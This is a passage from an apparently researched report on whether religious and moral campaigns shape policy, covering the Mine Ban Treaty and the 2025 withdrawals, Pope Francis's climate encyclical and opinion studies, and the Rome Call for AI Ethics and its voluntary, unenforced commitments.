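The ICBL's own annual report, the Landmine Monitor, is the main source on the treaty's results. The treaty's clearest success is the destruction of stockpiles. By late 2025, 94 states had finished destroying theirs, a total of more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Production has also become rare. The Monitor lists 12 countries as producers, all outside the treaty, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight are listed because they have not promised to stop permanently.

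Clearance has been slower. Norwegian People's Aid (2025) and other campaigners told a treaty meeting that 31 affected countries had become free of mines since joining the treaty. At least 65 states and other areas still have mines or probably do. In 2025 deminers cleared 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines (MAG, *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now*, 2026).

Casualties are far below the levels of the 1990s, but they have risen recently. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10% more than in 2024 and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). At least 1,955 of them died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). About 84% of the casualties were civilians.

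These totals include injuries from shells, bombs and other weapons that the treaty does not cover, so they do not directly measure its success. Factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020, while improvised mines caused 2,077. Armed groups, which cannot join the treaty, make many of the improvised mines. Myanmar and Syria, which are outside the treaty, accounted for half of all casualties in 2025, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

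It is also unclear how much of the long-term improvement is due to the treaty. Several of the wars that had filled countries with mines ended in the 1990s, so casualties would have fallen somewhat without it. The destruction of stockpiles is easier to attribute to the treaty, because it gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and few armies would otherwise have thrown away usable weapons on that scale.

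Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty, though for a time the norm against mines seemed to influence them a little. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, before the treaty existed, and China voted for a UN resolution supporting the treaty in 2009. But Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since its invasion in February 2022, and the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine in late 2024. The Monitor has also reported recent use by Myanmar, Iran and North Korea.

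In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow treaty member, of using mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. The Monitor's 2026 edition found evidence of new mines there but could not confirm who was responsible.

### Why did five states leave?

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland announced that their countries would leave the treaty. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown and that they had to consider every means of strengthening their defences (Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic States and Poland Withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on Anti-Personnel Mines*). Finland made a similar decision about two weeks later. The treaty requires six months' notice, and the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, records these dates:

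| State | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

No state had left the Mine Ban Treaty before the recent withdrawals, which *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) describes as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. The treaty had 166 parties at the start of December 2025, before the first withdrawals took effect, and now has 162. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined since early 2025.

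Ukraine instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty from 17 July 2025. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and a country at war that gives notice of withdrawal remains bound until the war ends. The Landmine Monitor therefore calls the suspension unlawful. The Monitor had already found growing signs that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines.

The Holy See objected to the withdrawals before they became formal. At a treaty meeting in June 2025, its representative in Geneva, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, said the Holy See was "deeply concerned" about states' plans to leave (Independent Catholic News (2025)). He appealed to governments to preserve the treaty's integrity and return to dialogue (Holy See (2025)). Cambodian survivors also appealed to the departing states. In *Call from Cambodian Campaigners*, Tun begged them to remember what mines had done to people like him.

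All five left anyway, including Poland and Lithuania, where most people are Catholic. The appeals concerned the harm that mines do to civilians, which the departing governments had known about when they joined. Their view of the danger from Russia had changed since then. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) points out that even modern mines designed to destroy themselves can fail and injure civilians, but a government can accept that and still decide that invasion would be worse.

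Busby's argument about how much states must sacrifice helps explain the change. In 1997 many governments believed, as Sommaruga did, that antipersonnel mines had little military value, so giving them up was a small sacrifice. It seemed a much larger one to Russia's neighbours after 2022, particularly since Russia had never accepted the ban. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warned that a ban which states follow only in peacetime will not work (UN News' *Adhering to bans on mines only in peace time will not work* (2025)). The rules on mines exist to restrain armies in war, when the temptation to break them is greatest.

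The norm has weakened but not collapsed. The five governments justified their decision in public and followed the legal procedure for withdrawal, which Finnemore and Sikkink would count as signs that they still recognised a norm. At a meeting of 126 states in December 2025, many delegations expressed "regret" at the departures (Donmez 2025, *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*). But the diplomatic consequences were minor. Canada, which had launched the Ottawa Process, also expressed regret but blamed Russia.

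Norway, another member of the original core group, also borders Russia and has stayed in the treaty. It may feel less exposed than the Baltic states because its border is short and far to the north. Leaving would also be more embarrassing for Norway because it hosted the negotiations in 1997 and has promoted the ban for decades.

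## Did religious leaders change climate policy or climate opinion?

Pope Francis published *Laudato Si'*, the first encyclical about the environment, on 18 June 2015, six months before nearly 200 governments met in Paris to negotiate a climate agreement. Several negotiators said the encyclical helped them reach that agreement. American researchers surveyed the public before and after it appeared, so there is much better evidence about its effect on opinion than there is for debt relief or landmines. They found small changes at most.

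In his encyclical of about 40,000 words, Francis accepted the scientific consensus that human activity has caused most recent warming, argued that the poor suffer most from it, and called action a moral duty. In *The late pope and the Paris Agreement*, Xiao (2025) recalls that governments argued in 2014 over whether a UN scientific report could describe the climate as a "global commons problem", and eventually moved the phrase to a footnote. Francis could be blunter, and called the climate a common good. Xiao also found the encyclical a little short on practical policy.

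### Did the encyclical help produce the Paris Agreement?

Many of the people involved in climate policy thought religious leaders had made a difference. Christiana Figueres, who led the UN's climate secretariat, said that Pope Francis's encyclical and the work of other faith groups had provided "a clear moral imperative" (UNFCCC's *First Anniversary of Pope Francis' Encyclical* (2016)). The economist Nicholas Stern called the encyclical "perfectly timed" and thought it had changed the weight of the argument (The Tablet's *Lord Stern* (2016)). Italy's environment minister, Gian Luca Galletti, gave the Pope part of the credit for the Paris climate deal two days after it was reached (ANSA's *Galletti, pope hail Paris climate deal* (2015)).

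This testimony comes from well-placed people, but none of them named a decision that would have gone differently without him. The encyclical came too late to influence some of the most important decisions. The European Union set its emissions target in October 2014, and the United States and China, the two largest emitters, announced theirs together the following month.

Oscar Soria, an environmental campaigner who had known Francis since the 1990s, told The Japan Times (2025) that the agreement's preamble mentions climate justice, fairness between generations and the rights of indigenous peoples because of Francis, and that early drafts had left them out. All three are prominent in Francis's teaching, but other people had been asking for them too. The 1992 UN climate convention already committed governments to protect the climate for future generations, and indigenous organisations had lobbied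 for their rights for years. The preamble also mentions "Mother Earth", a phrase that Bolivia had long promoted at the UN.

The best-known story about Francis and the Paris talks concerns Nicaragua, which objected to the deal in the final hours. The BBC's Harrabin, in *COP21*, reported a rumour that the Pope had telephoned Nicaragua's president. According to The Japan Times, Laurence Tubiana, a French diplomat and an architect of the agreement, later wrote that diplomats had asked Francis directly for help with Nicaragua. Her account makes the request credible but does not show that a call changed anyone's mind. Nicaragua did not join the agreement until October 2017, but a call could still have mattered if it kept Nicaragua from blocking the deal, since UN climate conferences work by consensus.

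The Holy See had little formal power in Paris because it was only an observer, and it did not join the Paris Agreement until 2022. Its delegation based its proposals on ten principles from the encyclical, according to New City.

Religious persuasion helped get debt relief through the United States Congress in 2000, but it made no such breakthrough on climate. On the last day in Paris, American officials insisted on changing the text to say that rich countries "should" rather than "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions, because they believed Congress would never accept a binding duty. Several Catholic Republicans had already rejected the Pope's argument. Jeb Bush, then running for president, said that he did not get his economic policy from his pope. Busby's work suggests that one reason for the difference is that debt relief was cheap, whereas cutting emissions would affect whole industries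 and the states that depend on them.

Francis probably added to the momentum behind the agreement and may have helped with one difficult government. But the main emitters had their own reasons for wanting a deal and would probably have reached a similar one without him.

### What did other religious groups do?

In August 2015 Muslim scholars and campaigners met in Istanbul and issued the Islamic Declaration on Global Climate Change, which called on rich countries and oil-producing states to phase out greenhouse gas emissions by mid-century at the latest. The demand was bold because several of the largest oil producers are Muslim countries. But Islam has no equivalent of the Holy See that could take the declaration into negotiations, and the Saudi government remained among the most resistant to ambitious targets. Figueres mentioned "many other faith groups" in her tribute but did not single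 out the declaration.

Faith networks, including Religions for Peace and the Global Catholic Climate Movement, helped gather more than 1.8 million signatures on a petition and presented it to the French president, François Hollande, in Paris. France also hosted religious leaders and secular thinkers at a Summit of Consciences for the Climate. Ségolène Royal, then the environment minister, said the encyclical had given her government the idea for the summit (Aleteia's *The Pope in Dubai very good news says president of COP21* (2023)). But the summit took place in July, barely a month after the encyclical, so some of the planning had probably begun before it came out.

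Religious organisations make up only about 3% of the NGOs accredited to the UN climate talks, and more than 80% of those religious organisations are Christian, according to *COP and the Cloth*. Religion News Service reported that some religious groups opposed any deal in Paris because they thought global warming was a myth or feared for the economy.

### Did churches sell their fossil fuel shares?

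Many religious institutions decided to stop investing in fossil fuels. The World Council of Churches did so in 2014, a year before Pope Francis's encyclical *Laudato si'*, but Francis does seem to have brought more Catholics into the movement. On the encyclical's first anniversary, four Australian Catholic organisations announced that they would sell all their holdings in coal, oil and gas, which they described as the first joint Catholic divestment anywhere. Hundreds of Catholic institutions have since announced similar plans, but American bishops have held back, according to Sojourners' *Defying Pope's Calls for Climate Action, U.S. Catholic Bishops Cling To Fossil*.

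As shareholders, the Church of England's investment bodies spent years pressing oil companies to bring their plans into line with the Paris Agreement. In 2023 they concluded that the companies had not done enough and decided to sell their shares.

### Did American bishops pass the message on?

A pope reaches most Catholics through bishops and parish priests, or through the news. Danielsen, DiLeo and Burke, two professors and a graduate of Creighton University, a Jesuit university in Nebraska, examined what American bishops wrote in their own diocesan publications between June 2014 and June 2019. They collected 12,077 columns by 201 bishops, covering 171 of the country's 178 Catholic dioceses. The university's summary, Newswise's *U.S. bishops silent on moral issue of climate change, new study finds*, gives the main results:

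- 93 columns (0.8%) mentioned climate change at all;
- 56 described it as real or already happening;
- 29 described it as urgent;
- 74% of the bishops never mentioned it.

Only 59 of the 211 columns that referred to *Laudato Si'* mentioned climate change, and the same number mentioned abortion. In the encyclical, Francis had mentioned climate change 24 times and abortion once. The three researchers wrote in Religion News Service's *Study* (2021) that only nine columns in the collection named a particular climate policy, such as the Paris Agreement. They suspected that the bishops' political conservatism was a cause, but said that their data could not prove it.

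Bishops can also communicate outside their columns, and some dioceses did practical work instead. By 2025, 32 dioceses had joined the Laudato Si' Action Platform, a seven-year commitment to become more sustainable. But few Catholics heard the message at church either. In a July 2015 survey, 40% of American Catholics knew about the encyclical, and 23% of those, or about one Catholic in eleven, had heard about it at Mass. By October, 18% of Catholics said they had heard the Pope's views on global warming discussed in church, while 56% had come across them in the media (Religion News Service's *Pope moves the needle on global warming. A little*).

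According to Boston College's *Climate silence*, nearly 90% of Christian leaders in the United States think humans contribute to climate change, but about half of the religious leaders surveyed had never discussed it with their congregations.

### Did the encyclical change American opinion?

American Catholics were divided over climate change before Pope Francis wrote about it. A Pew survey in 2015 found that 62% of Catholic Democrats, but only 24% of Catholic Republicans, believed that humans were warming the planet. Many campaigners hoped the Pope could reach the Republicans. Researchers called the change they were looking for the "Francis effect".

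The most encouraging results came from Edward Maibach and colleagues at George Mason and Yale universities, who surveyed the same people twice (George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *The Francis Effect* (2015)). They interviewed about 900 Americans, including 222 Catholics, in February and March 2015 and again in October, after the encyclical and Francis's visit to the United States. Reports in the National Catholic Reporter and Commonweal give these figures for the Catholics:

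| Catholics who said that | Spring 2015 | Autumn 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| global warming is happening | 64% | 74% |
| they are certain it is happening | 31% | 44% |
| it will harm the world's poor | 42% | 62% |
| it is a major moral issue | 18% | 23% |
| human activity causes it | 57% | 56% |

Americans in general moved in the same direction, but less. The share who thought global warming was happening rose from 62% to 66%. When asked directly, 17% of Americans and 35% of Catholics said the Pope had influenced their views, though most of those Catholics said only "a little".

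Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) were more pessimistic in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics*. They interviewed 1,381 people in the week before the encyclical came out and a separate group of 1,374 in the two weeks after. News of it had leaked early, so 16% of the first group had already heard of it, compared with 29% of the second. Li and colleagues combined the groups and compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not.

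Overall, people who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than people who had not, but they were more polarised. Liberals who knew about it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who knew about it were less concerned than other conservatives. The same was true among Catholics. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also rated the Pope as less credible on climate change. Li and colleagues think these Catholics felt torn between their church and their political allies, and resolved the conflict by deciding that the Pope was not an authority on the subject.

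The evidence suggests that conservatives found the Pope less credible because of his climate appeal, but not that he made them more sceptical about climate change. Li told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the appeal had "backfired" with conservatives, but the differences were small, and people with strong views on climate change may simply have been more likely to notice the encyclical. Li and colleagues checked this with 602 people they had interviewed both before and after the encyclical. The 175 who first heard of it between the two interviews did not become significantly more polarised about climate change, though respondents still seemed to judge the Pope's credibility by whether they liked his message.

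Landrum and colleagues (2017) studied the same 602 people and found that the encyclical had no direct effect on how serious they thought climate change was. It did make the Pope more credible on the subject, mainly among liberals (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Pope's Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*), and people who found him credible were more concerned. The encyclical may therefore have raised concern indirectly, but people who already worried about the climate might have found the Pope credible because he agreed with them.

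Churchgoers may have been more open to persuasion. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, also used surveys of the same people before and after the encyclical. They found that Catholics who regularly went to church became more likely than others to believe that global warming was happening and to see climate change as a religious issue. But only the change in their factual beliefs affected their views on policy. In this case the Pope's moral authority seems to have mattered most when he used it to vouch for the science, even though critics such as the former senator Rick Santorum had told him to leave science to scientists and stick to morality.

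Experiments avoid the problem of people choosing which messages to notice, because researchers decide who sees each one. *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis' Laudato* (Buckley 2020) tested whether a religious leader could unite a divided church. Some Catholic voters saw a message from Francis about the environment, and others saw a similar message from unnamed environmental leaders. Francis influenced conservative and very religious Catholics, but no more than other Catholics, so the gap between them remained. His influence depended most on whether people already approved of his leadership.

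Pew Research Center ran a similar experiment with more than 3,000 American adults. It told a third of them that many religious leaders, including the Pope, saw a moral duty to protect the environment. Another third read a statement about scientists, and the rest read nothing. Overall, neither statement significantly changed how much harm people thought humans were doing. Catholics who read about religious leaders became more likely to say that humans cause harm, but so did Catholics who read about scientists, so the effect did not depend on a religious messenger.

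### Why do the studies seem to disagree?

The researchers measured different things. In Maibach and colleagues' survey, Catholics became more concerned and more certain that the planet was warming, but no more likely to blame human activity. Li and colleagues combined three questions into a single score, and two of them were about human causes and the scientific consensus, so someone could become more worried about climate change while their score barely changed.

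The two studies also measured opinion at different times. Li and colleagues finished interviewing on 2 July, two weeks after the encyclical appeared. Maibach and colleagues began their second round on 30 September, just after Francis visited the United States, where he addressed Congress and attracted extensive press coverage. The results from Maibach and colleagues therefore reflect the encyclical, the visit and everything else that happened between March and October. Researchers from the University of Michigan and Muhlenberg College, who polled Americans that September, thought severe drought had also made people more likely to accept that the planet was warming (Brookings' *The Francis effect on the Greenhouse Effect*).

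Maibach and colleagues interviewed the same people twice, which shows how individuals changed but not why, unless there is a comparison group that did not receive the message. Catholics moved more than other Americans, which is some evidence that the Pope was responsible. Any single figure from a sample of 222 has a margin of error of roughly seven percentage points. Re-interviewing the same people measures changes more precisely than that, but the five-point rise in Catholics who saw climate change as a major moral issue could still be chance. The 20-point rise in those who expected it to harm the poor is much less likely to be chance.

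Li and colleagues had far more respondents, but they compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not, and these groups differed in other ways, such as how closely they followed the news. Someone who learned about the encyclical from a conservative radio host had heard an attack on it and might never have read any of it.

People are also poor judges of what has influenced them. In Maibach and colleagues' survey, 35% of Catholics said the Pope had influenced their views on global warming, but only 4% said their views had changed in the past year. Some may have meant that he strengthened an opinion they already held, and others may just have wanted to praise him. The same caution applies to polls taken after the 2026 encyclical on AI.

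Together, these studies suggest that Francis slightly increased concern about climate change, mostly among people already sympathetic to him or his message. *Polarized U.S. publics, Pope Francis, and climate change* (Landrum and Vasquez, 2020) reviewed the research and reached a similar view. It found strong evidence that conservatives and liberals responded differently, but only correlational evidence that Francis had an overall effect.

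### Is a pope more persuasive outside the United States?

Italy should be an easier place for a pope to change minds. About 72% of Italians identified as Catholic in 2019, and 91% had a favourable view of Francis in 2014. In *Pope Francis as an influential leader*, Ladini and Faggiana (2024) tested his influence there on poverty rather than climate. At Easter 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Francis suggested a universal basic wage for workers without secure incomes. Over the next few weeks, Ladini and Faggiana asked 4,601 Italians whether they supported a basic income for all workers. They told a random half that Pope Francis had proposed it, and the other half that "some people" had.

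Francis's name raised the share who were totally in favour from 20.9% to 26.0%, but the share in favour to any degree rose only from 68.2% to 70.1%. His name mostly turned mild supporters into strong ones rather than winning over opponents. That can still help a campaign, since strong supporters are more likely to act.

The effect depended on how much people trusted him. On a four-point scale of support, his endorsement raised the average by 0.21 points among people who trusted him most and lowered it by 0.17 points among those who did not trust him at all. The effect was also stronger on the political left. Practising Catholics responded only slightly more than other people, and that difference could have been due to chance.

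The experiment has some weaknesses. Ladini and Faggiana used an online panel that people had chosen to join, and asked about trust in the Pope after mentioning him. They also compared him with "some people", so another well-known name might have worked as well. Still, because they assigned the two versions at random, they can be more confident than the American survey researchers that the Pope's name caused the difference.

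Pope Francis's influence in Italy did not extend to every subject. Ladini and Faggiana describe an experiment by Mrchkovska and colleagues (2023), who showed Italians a moral message from *Laudato Si'* and asked whether they would support a petition for a tax on meat. On average, the message did not substantially change support, and among very religious people it reduced it. The result may differ from the one for basic income partly because many respondents would have gained money from a basic income but lost some to a meat tax.

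### Did any effect last?

Any change in American opinion seems to have been short-lived or too small to notice. Landrum and Vasquez describe the increases in concern as "small, potentially temporary". Just under half of American Catholics attributed global warming to human activity in 2015 (PBS's *Can Pope Francis Bridge the Political Divide over Climate Change?*), and 44% did in 2023 (Inside Climate News' *Religious Leaders May Be Key to Breaking Climate Action Gridlock, Poll Suggests*). Both figures come from Pew, though the questions may have differed. Two national polls are not enough to tell whether belief would have fallen further without Francis.

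Many Catholics never learned about the encyclical or soon forgot it. In a Georgetown University survey in March 2024, only a third of American Catholics were familiar with it. By then Francis had published a shorter sequel, *Laudate Deum*, in which he complained that the world was not responding fast enough. His successor, Leo XIV, called the Paris Agreement "our strongest tool" in a message during the November 2025 climate summit in Brazil and said that politicians were failing to act (Catholic News Service's *'Creation is crying out,' pope says in new message to COP30* (2025)).

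The encyclical has had a more lasting effect on Catholic organisations. The Global Catholic Climate Movement, which began shortly before the encyclical, renamed itself the Laudato Si' Movement in 2021. It now works in about 140 countries and has trained some 20,000 local leaders. Tubiana told AFP that the encyclical had "inspired" a new generation of Christian climate activists (TerraDaily). Some of them would surely have become activists anyway, but the encyclical gave them a text that their bishops could not easily contradict, even if they could ignore it.

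## What is the Rome Call, and what does signing it require?

The Rome Call for AI Ethics is the best-known religious initiative aimed directly at technology companies. Microsoft and IBM signed it when it launched on 28 February 2020, and other companies, universities and leaders of many religions have signed since. Signatories commit to little that an outsider could check.

The Pontifical Academy for Life, which studies bioethics for the Vatican, drafted the Call with the Italian government and worked with technology companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Religion News Service's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024). So some of the companies whose conduct the Call addresses helped develop it. In April 2021 Pope Francis created the RenAIssance Foundation to promote the Call. Its scientific director is Paolo Benanti, a priest who teaches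 the ethics of technology in Rome and advised Francis on AI.

### What does the document contain?

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2020) is only a few pages long and covers three areas.

The Rome Call's section on ethics borrows from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It requires AI to include everyone, serve the good of humanity and of each person, and help protect the planet. It also demands, more concretely, that people know when they are interacting with a machine.

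The part on education mostly concerns schools and governments. It calls for new curricula that span the humanities, science and technology, and for older people to have access to offline services during the shift to digital ones.

The part on rights comes closest to policy. It proposes considering a "duty of explanation", under which people could learn the logic behind an algorithm's decision. It also supports new regulation, especially of technologies that pose a higher risk to human rights, such as facial recognition.

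The document ends with six principles for what the Vatican calls "algorethics", meaning ethics that developers build into an algorithm from the start. Each principle is a single line that leaves the details open, so the last column of this table gives an example of what a developer might do to follow it.

| Principle | What the Call requires | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | AI systems must be explainable "in principle" | Give a rejected loan applicant the main reasons for the decision |
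| Inclusion | Everyone's needs count, so that all can benefit | Test a product with disabled people and in several languages |
| Responsibility | Designers and users of AI must act responsibly and transparently | Name a manager who answers for the system's failures |
| Impartiality | AI must not create bias or act on it | Compare error rates for different groups and correct large gaps |
| Reliability | AI must work reliably | Test a system before release and monitor it afterwards |
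| Security and privacy | AI must be secure and respect users' privacy | Protect the system from attack and limit the personal data it keeps |

The Rome Call's principles reflect the concerns of early 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT's release. They cover bias and privacy but not alignment or the loss of human control over AI, though a generous reader might fit those two under reliability.

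The summary in the RenAIssance Foundation's *The call* is stricter than the document that companies signed. In the summary, AI systems must be "understandable to all" and someone must always take responsibility for what a machine does. The signed text requires only that systems be explainable "in principle". This difference matters a lot for today's language models, because even their developers can only partly explain why a model gives a particular answer.

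### Who has signed it?

The RenAIssance Foundation's *The First Signatories* names five people who signed at the launch. They were Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, then president of the academy; Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, an executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, the head of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano, Italy's innovation minister. David Sassoli, the president of the European Parliament, attended and gave a speech. Other signers followed in several waves:

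| Date | New signers |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Eight universities |
| January 2023 | Jewish and Muslim leaders |
| April 2024 | Cisco, which makes networking equipment |
| Spring 2024 | Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury |
| July 2024 | Sixteen religious leaders, at a meeting of eleven religions in Hiroshima |
| June 2025 | Qualcomm, which designs chips |
| October 2025 | Salesforce, which sells business software |

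The universities joined at a summit at Notre Dame, a Catholic university in Indiana. Thirty-six sent representatives but only eight signed, according to Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. The eight included secular institutions such as the University of Florida and the University of Johannesburg.

The Jewish and Muslim leaders signed at the Vatican. The RenAIssance Foundation organised the event with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, whose patron is the foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, and a commission of the Chief Rabbinate of Israel. Microsoft, IBM and the FAO reaffirmed their support there. When Welby signed the following year, Vatican News (2024) said the Call aimed to create a sense of shared responsibility among governments, companies and other institutions.

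Smaller organisations have continued to join. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the RenAIssance Foundation added five to its civil society list, including a Catholic girls' school in Dallas and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya, a Shia Muslim group. Individuals can also endorse the Call, but the foundation's *Endorsers* lists only 19, most of them academics. The foundation has not announced another company signatory since Salesforce.

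Most of the companies building the most capable AI appear not to have signed. None of the foundation's announcements since January 2023 is about OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (RenAIssance Foundation, 2025) lists Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as examples of the "global technology leaders" that had already endorsed the Call. The foundation would probably have named Google or OpenAI there if either had signed.

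Microsoft and IBM have signed the Rome Call and develop their own AI models, but most of the companies that would be critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense have not signed.

### What did the Hiroshima meeting add?

The largest group of religious signers joined on 10 July 2024, at the end of a two-day meeting in Hiroshima. More than 150 people from 13 countries attended, according to the Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The academy organised the meeting with its two partners from the 2023 event and Religions for Peace Japan. The religions involved included Buddhism, Hinduism, Zoroastrianism and the Bahá'í faith. Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) also mentions Shinto, Confucianism and Sikhism.

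Andrea Ciucci, a priest who helped to coordinate the meeting, told Religion News Service that it had not been easy to bring Muslim and Jewish representatives together. If religions sat down to discuss theology, he said, "we will never get out of it alive", so he thought a practical subject helped.

The organisers also claimed that the Call's platform was "representative of most people on the planet", reasoning that 85% of the world's people identify with a religion and that leaders of all the major religions had signed. But very few of those people chose the leaders who signed, and most have probably never heard of the document.

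The meeting produced two new texts. Benanti presented the first, the Hiroshima Addendum, which applies the six principles to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video. The full wording, in Religions for Peace Japan's *Hiroshima Addendum*, is more specific in places than the original Call. Under transparency, users must be able to recognise machine-made content immediately. Under accountability, the Addendum calls for standards to certify where digital content comes from and a reliable way to trace its history. Under inclusion, it calls for generative AI to respect the world's variety of cultures and languages. But it sets no deadlines and does not assign anyone to write the standards.

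The second text, the Hiroshima Appeal, is mainly about war. In Religions for Peace Japan's *AI Ethics for Peace Hiroshima Appeal*, the participants warn that armies are already using autonomous weapons and that governments might one day leave the use of nuclear weapons to AI. They ground their appeal in the Golden Rule, the teaching that people should not do to others what they would not want done to themselves. They call for:

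- an immediate end to all armed conflicts;
- the abolition of nuclear weapons;
- a worldwide commitment to use AI only for good and to avoid using it to harm or destroy life.

Taken literally, the last demand would rule out using AI to select targets in any war. But the Appeal does not propose a treaty or define the weapons it would prohibit. The landmine campaign, by contrast, asked governments to give up one type of weapon, and anyone could tell whether they had.

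### What must signers do?

The Call's sponsors "express their desire to work together" to promote its principles, but the text contains no promise to obey them. The RenAIssance Foundation used much stronger language in *AI Ethics* (2023), its press release about the Jewish and Muslim signing, where it claimed that the Call "binds its signatories to comply". Tech Monitor, a technology news site, more accurately called it a "non-legally binding agreement".

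The clearest list of duties is on the RenAIssance Foundation's *Join Us* page, for organisations that want to sign. They have to:

- make concrete commitments to apply the principles;
- promote the principles in their own field, and involve partners who might sign too;
- report on what they have done under the Call;
- give the Call visibility.

Two of these four duties are about publicity for the Call. The reporting duty could help outsiders follow what a signer does, but the foundation sets no format or deadline for reports and does not promise to publish them. It asks only about initiatives, so a company could report a new ethics course for its engineers and leave out a product that discriminated against some of its users.

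The foundation's terms mention no audits, complaints procedure, penalties or process for expelling anyone. They exclude applicants whose policies or actions are incompatible with the principles, but the foundation gives no test for incompatibility, and the condition doesn't apply to organisations that have already joined.

Other voluntary schemes require more than the Rome Call. In 2023 the G7 countries agreed on a code of conduct for AI developers through the Hiroshima AI Process, which is unrelated to the religious meeting. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* explains that the G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor companies that adopt the code. Participating companies now answer a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. Companies can still describe themselves generously, but readers can compare their answers and notice what they left out.

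The RenAIssance Foundation has recently focused on education and dialogue instead. Its *Peace and AI* (2026) reports that a three-year agreement with the University for Peace, which has a UN mandate, took effect in February 2026, and that Ciucci has announced a master's programme on peace and AI. The foundation also reported that the academy signed a further agreement with the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace in November 2026. Neither agreement is about checking what companies do.

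### How does it compare with a binding law?

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties that overlap with some of the Call's principles. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, distinguishes these duties, which include transparency, from the voluntary code of practice that helps companies meet them (*European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, 2025).

Under the Call, "each person must be aware when he or she is interacting with a machine", but it does not specify who must tell them. The Act requires the provider to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Providers of generative AI must also mark its output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial, with exceptions such as tools that only help with routine editing. A company that breaks these rules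 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Hiroshima Addendum's demand for recognisable AI output resembles the EU AI Act's rule on marking. The Addendum cannot have inspired that rule, because EU governments gave the Act final approval in May 2024, two months before the Addendum appeared.

The Call is broader than the Act on explainability. Its principle applies to every AI system, whereas the Act gives people a right to an explanation only when certain high-risk systems contribute to decisions that seriously affect them. Unlike the legislators, the Call's drafters did not have to decide which explanations companies could reasonably provide and regulators could enforce.

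### Has signing changed what companies do?

There is no good public evidence that the Rome Call has changed what the companies that signed it do. Their own statements suggest they signed because they thought they already followed its principles. IBM Research's *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics* traces the company's approach to its 2018 Principles for Trust and Transparency and its internal AI ethics board, and does not credit the Call with any change. IBM has also pointed out that its own principles include all six of the Call's. Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, said the Call "complements" the company's existing principles, according to TelecomDrive's *Qualcomm signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025).

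Under its rules for joining, the foundation looks for organisations that have already shown a commitment to AI ethics "through concrete actions". If signers behave better than other companies, they may have done so before they signed.

Any effect of the Call is most likely to show up in facial recognition, which it singles out as high-risk. In June 2020, less than four months after the launch, IBM told the US Congress that it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition. Microsoft said the same week that it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a federal law. But Amazon, which was not one of the original signers, also suspended police use of its system that week. All three companies acted during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which are a far more likely explanation than the Call.

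The RenAIssance Foundation says that signing involves "a relevant engagement in terms of costs and industrial commitment". Companies could support this by naming a product that they changed or delayed because of the Call, and showing that they had no other reason to do so. Companies may have made such changes or delays without publishing them, but the case for crediting the Call would need evidence of them.

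### Is the Call a form of ethics-washing?

A company could use the Call for ethics-washing. A signer gets a ceremony at the Vatican, favourable publicity and a place on the foundation's website, and nobody checks its conduct afterwards. An association with the Pope might also help a company commercially by reassuring its clients. Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on AI ethics, told Religion News Service that technology companies' clients increasingly want reassurance about bias, discrimination and privacy.

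Some critics doubt that the Vatican's statements on AI have much practical effect. In *AI Jesus*, written for the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2025) writes that Rome has "a hard time converting good texts into good deeds". He found that the creator of an exhibition of AI-generated animal videos in a Salzburg church had never heard of any Vatican guidelines on AI. However, his complaint is about the Vatican's guidance in general, and his example concerns a church rather than a company. He also thinks Francis was probably trying to influence decision-makers over the long term.

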